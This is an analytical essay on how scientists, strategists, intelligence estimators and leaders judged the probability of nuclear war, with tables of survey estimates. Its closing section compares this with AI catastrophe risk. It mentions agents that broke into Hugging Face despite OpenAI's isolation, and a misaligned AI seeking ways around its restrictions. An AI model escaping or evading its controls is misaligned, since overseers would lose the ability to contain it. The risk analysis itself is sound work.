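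Linus Pauling, whom Ballantyne calls a trespasser for his views on vitamin C, said in 1983 that nuclear war was "very much a matter of science" (*Out of the Nuclear Shadow*, 2015). C. P. Snow, a British novelist and civil servant who had trained in chemistry, went further in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists. He said that if countries failed to agree to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would speed up, more states would get the bomb, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty and thought scientists knew it more directly than any politician.

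Snow's prediction included accidents and acts of madness, though people often remember it as a prediction of nuclear war. His condition was only partly met, because in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except underground ones. The arms race continued and China tested a bomb in 1964, but by 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests.

Snow was right that a constant yearly risk, however small, makes an explosion almost certain over enough years. But his ten-year deadline depended on how large the yearly risk was. To be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, he would have had to put the yearly risk at about 37%, and he could not have gotten that number from physics or statistics.

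The best-known scientific judgment of the danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. Midnight originally meant nuclear war. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and at seventeen minutes in 1991. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that nobody has defined its scale, so we can't tell whether five minutes means twice the risk of ten. The people who set it may also want to promote arms control. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came when the clock was showing less danger than in 1953. Scouras still thinks the clock has followed the broad trends in the danger.

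### Officers and strategists

Officers knew about the weapons, war plans and firing procedures, and much of this was secret. According to *Principals with Agency* (2022), civilian policymakers defer to officers when the armed forces have a near monopoly on information, and sometimes even when they do not have one. But no officer had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven is said to have made this point to a general by telling him that they had both fought the same number of nuclear wars.

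The decision to use nuclear weapons was also not up to officers. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* suggests that American military leaders were more willing to use these weapons than top civilian leaders in several Cold War crises, though he wants more research on this. An officer who judged the risk by what he would have done himself could easily have got it wrong.

The civilian strategists replied that careful reasoning could replace experience. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, estimated that an attack might kill from 2 million to 160 million Americans, and he estimated how long the economy would take to recover in each case. Like Wohlstetter's study of air bases, these estimates covered only what would follow if war came. Kahn also described several ways a war could start, but he had no comparable method for estimating how likely each was.

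Strategists did not agree on how to study the subject either. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes intense arguments between mathematicians and social scientists at RAND in the 1950s. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling worried about unplanned wars that might begin with an accident, a false alarm or deliberate mischief. He wanted forces that could survive an attack, and thought they would help against these dangers too.

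### Intelligence estimators and political leaders

American intelligence estimators knew a great deal about Soviet weapons, but their job was to judge foreign governments, and American actions could also lead to war. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Under Soviet military doctrine, an exercise was a useful pretext for a surprise attack. Jane Booker, a statistician who contributed to Scouras's book, writes that Soviet leaders assumed Americans thought the same way and so suspected a real attack.

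In 1984 American agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of war. A presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and thought the agencies had been too confident. Historians still argue about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

Political leaders at least knew what they themselves were willing to do, but two men who managed the Cuban missile crisis together gave estimates that differ by a factor of more than thirty. President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviet Union going "all the way to war" had seemed to him between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been at most about one in a hundred. Kennedy didn't say he meant nuclear war, which may explain part of the gap.

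Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew what had happened on one Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping depth charges to make it surface, and its captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The launch needed the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to surface instead. The story became public only in 2002. Scouras notes that Kennedy and Bundy might have allowed for such incidents without knowing of this one, so we can't say how it would have changed their estimates of the probability of war.

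People who had held high office didn't agree later either. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer who studies nuclear risk, quotes two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger thought the country would depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara thought that doing so would "destroy nations".

### Evidence inside organisations

The submarine case depended on a rule about who had to agree to a launch. Physicists, strategists and presidents rarely studied such rules, or how well people followed them. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, was one of the first to do so. His *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) proposed fitting weapons with locks and with sensors that would stop a warhead from exploding unless someone had authorised its use.

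Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* reprints a recollection in which a former RAND analyst, apparently Iklé, writes that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single person could sometimes have set one off. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that there were no experts on the subject, only people who read the newspapers and RAND's reports "with more or less vivid imaginations". One group trusted the armed forces' safety techniques, while the other pointed to about 50 known weapons failures. None of the failures had caused a nuclear explosion, so both groups could cite them as evidence.

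The engineers who built the weapons could not settle the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, on how small the chance of an accident had to be. The report set a target but didn't show that the weapons met it. A weapons laboratory later wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", according to a history released to the National Security Archive.

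Much of the best evidence on the probability of nuclear war came out after the Cold War. For his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan searched military records for near-accidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

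The alarm was itself a safety measure, and Sagan argued that adding safeguards can create new ways for things to go wrong. He also argued that organisations learn less from their mistakes than they should because people have reasons to hide them. If he is right, a president who asked his commanders how safe the system was would have got an overly reassuring answer.

But a near-accident doesn't show how likely a war was. The fighters at Volk Field stopped, and a war would have needed further mistakes after take-off. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, drew on the same history to argue that deterrence is reliable. Booker thinks both men interpreted that history to fit the views they already held.

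### What 45 years without war can show

If each year has the same independent chance p of nuclear war, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to the 45 years from 1945 to 1990 and the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 45 years without one | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 40% | 19% |
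| 0.2% | 91% | 85% |

The absence of nuclear war from 1945 to 1990 is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 0.2%. Someone who thought these last two figures equally likely in 1945 should still have given the higher one a 31% chance of being right in 1990.

The formula also assumes the same risk every year, which is certainly false. If Kennedy's odds of one in three were right, and the war would have been nuclear, the Cuban crisis alone carried as much risk as 45 years at 0.9% a year. If Bundy's one in a hundred was right, it carried as much as 45 years at 0.02% a year.

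There is stronger evidence against some estimates of nuclear terrorism. In 2007 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 10% to 20% a year. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of no attack in the 19 years since would have been 14%, and at 20% only about 1%. David Albright, also a physicist, said in 2005 that the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion was below 1% over ten years. Physicists know how hard it is to build a bomb, but the disagreement was also about whether a terrorist group would get the material and try.

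### Later estimates

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier surveys. In one from 1997, 11 nuclear specialists gave a median probability of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and a group of 23 interested laypeople said 30%.

In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists in proliferation and national security how likely a nuclear attack was, anywhere in the world, within ten years. The median answer was 20% and the mean 29%, but the answers ran from 0 to 100%. Scouras thinks this spread was probably due to poor questioning and real ignorance. He also doubts that anyone is an expert on all the factors. He says the survey confused what the group might know together, if it could reach a consensus, with the sum of what its members knew separately.

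Hellman split the question into steps in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, a rate of 6% a year. One of the three did, so he put the yearly chance of such a crisis at 2%. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and used the same range for the chance that this would grow into full-scale war. Together, these give a yearly chance of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5%. He calls this a lower bound because it covers only one route to war.

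Even the first step is estimated from only three events, and the other two steps are estimated by judgment. Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett published a fuller model in 2018, with 14 scenarios that differ in whether the attack is deliberate, whether a crisis or conventional war comes first, and whether there is a false alarm. They collected 60 historical incidents to begin estimating the probabilities, but did not calculate a total.

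In 2024, Williams and her colleagues asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters.

| Estimate | Event | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.7% |
| Lugar survey, median | Nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
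| Hellman, 2008 | Use of a nuclear weapon after a crisis like Cuba | 0.2% to 1% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale nuclear war after such a crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The rows describe different events, so the figures shouldn't match. But most of them are so low that decades of peace provide little evidence for one over another.

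Specialists and superforecasters in the 2024 study held similar views on the main disputes in nuclear policy, such as whether deterrence is fragile, so those disputes don't explain the fivefold gap. Most specialists didn't exaggerate the danger from the region they knew best either. Only those who chose the Korean Peninsula gave their region a significantly higher share of the risk than other specialists did. The two groups also nearly agreed on how much six policies, including a secure communications network between leaders, would together reduce the risk. The median specialist estimated 50% and the median superforecaster 42%.

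Participants disagreed about whether a nuclear weapon going off by accident before 2030 would raise or lower their estimates. About 15% would lower theirs, because they would expect governments to respond by making the weapons safer.

Forecasters with excellent records can differ by far more than these two groups did. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight such forecasters estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

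### The comparison with AI

The comparison between nuclear war and AI catastrophe is strongest for evidence about organisations. An expert on neural networks would not necessarily have known how well OpenAI had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, just as a physicist in 1958 would not have known who could reach a bomb unsupervised. Employees of AI companies have some of the best evidence, which the companies have reasons to keep private.

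The specialists on both subjects also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters, which may be partly because people who already think a danger is likely are more inclined to study it.

The comparison fails in part because nuclear specialists knew how the weapons worked, what they had done to two cities, and which governments owned them, whereas nobody has seen an AI system that could disempower humanity. Locks on bombs also work partly because bombs don't try to open them, but a misaligned AI system might look for ways around its restrictions. Iklé's methods would help to stop a careless employee from releasing such a system, but might not stop the system itself.

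Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence about AI than about nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war rose and fell, but the weapons of 1990 worked on much the same principles as those of 1960. AI systems change within months, so a safe year with today's systems is weak evidence that the more capable ones in Carlsmith's premises would be safe.
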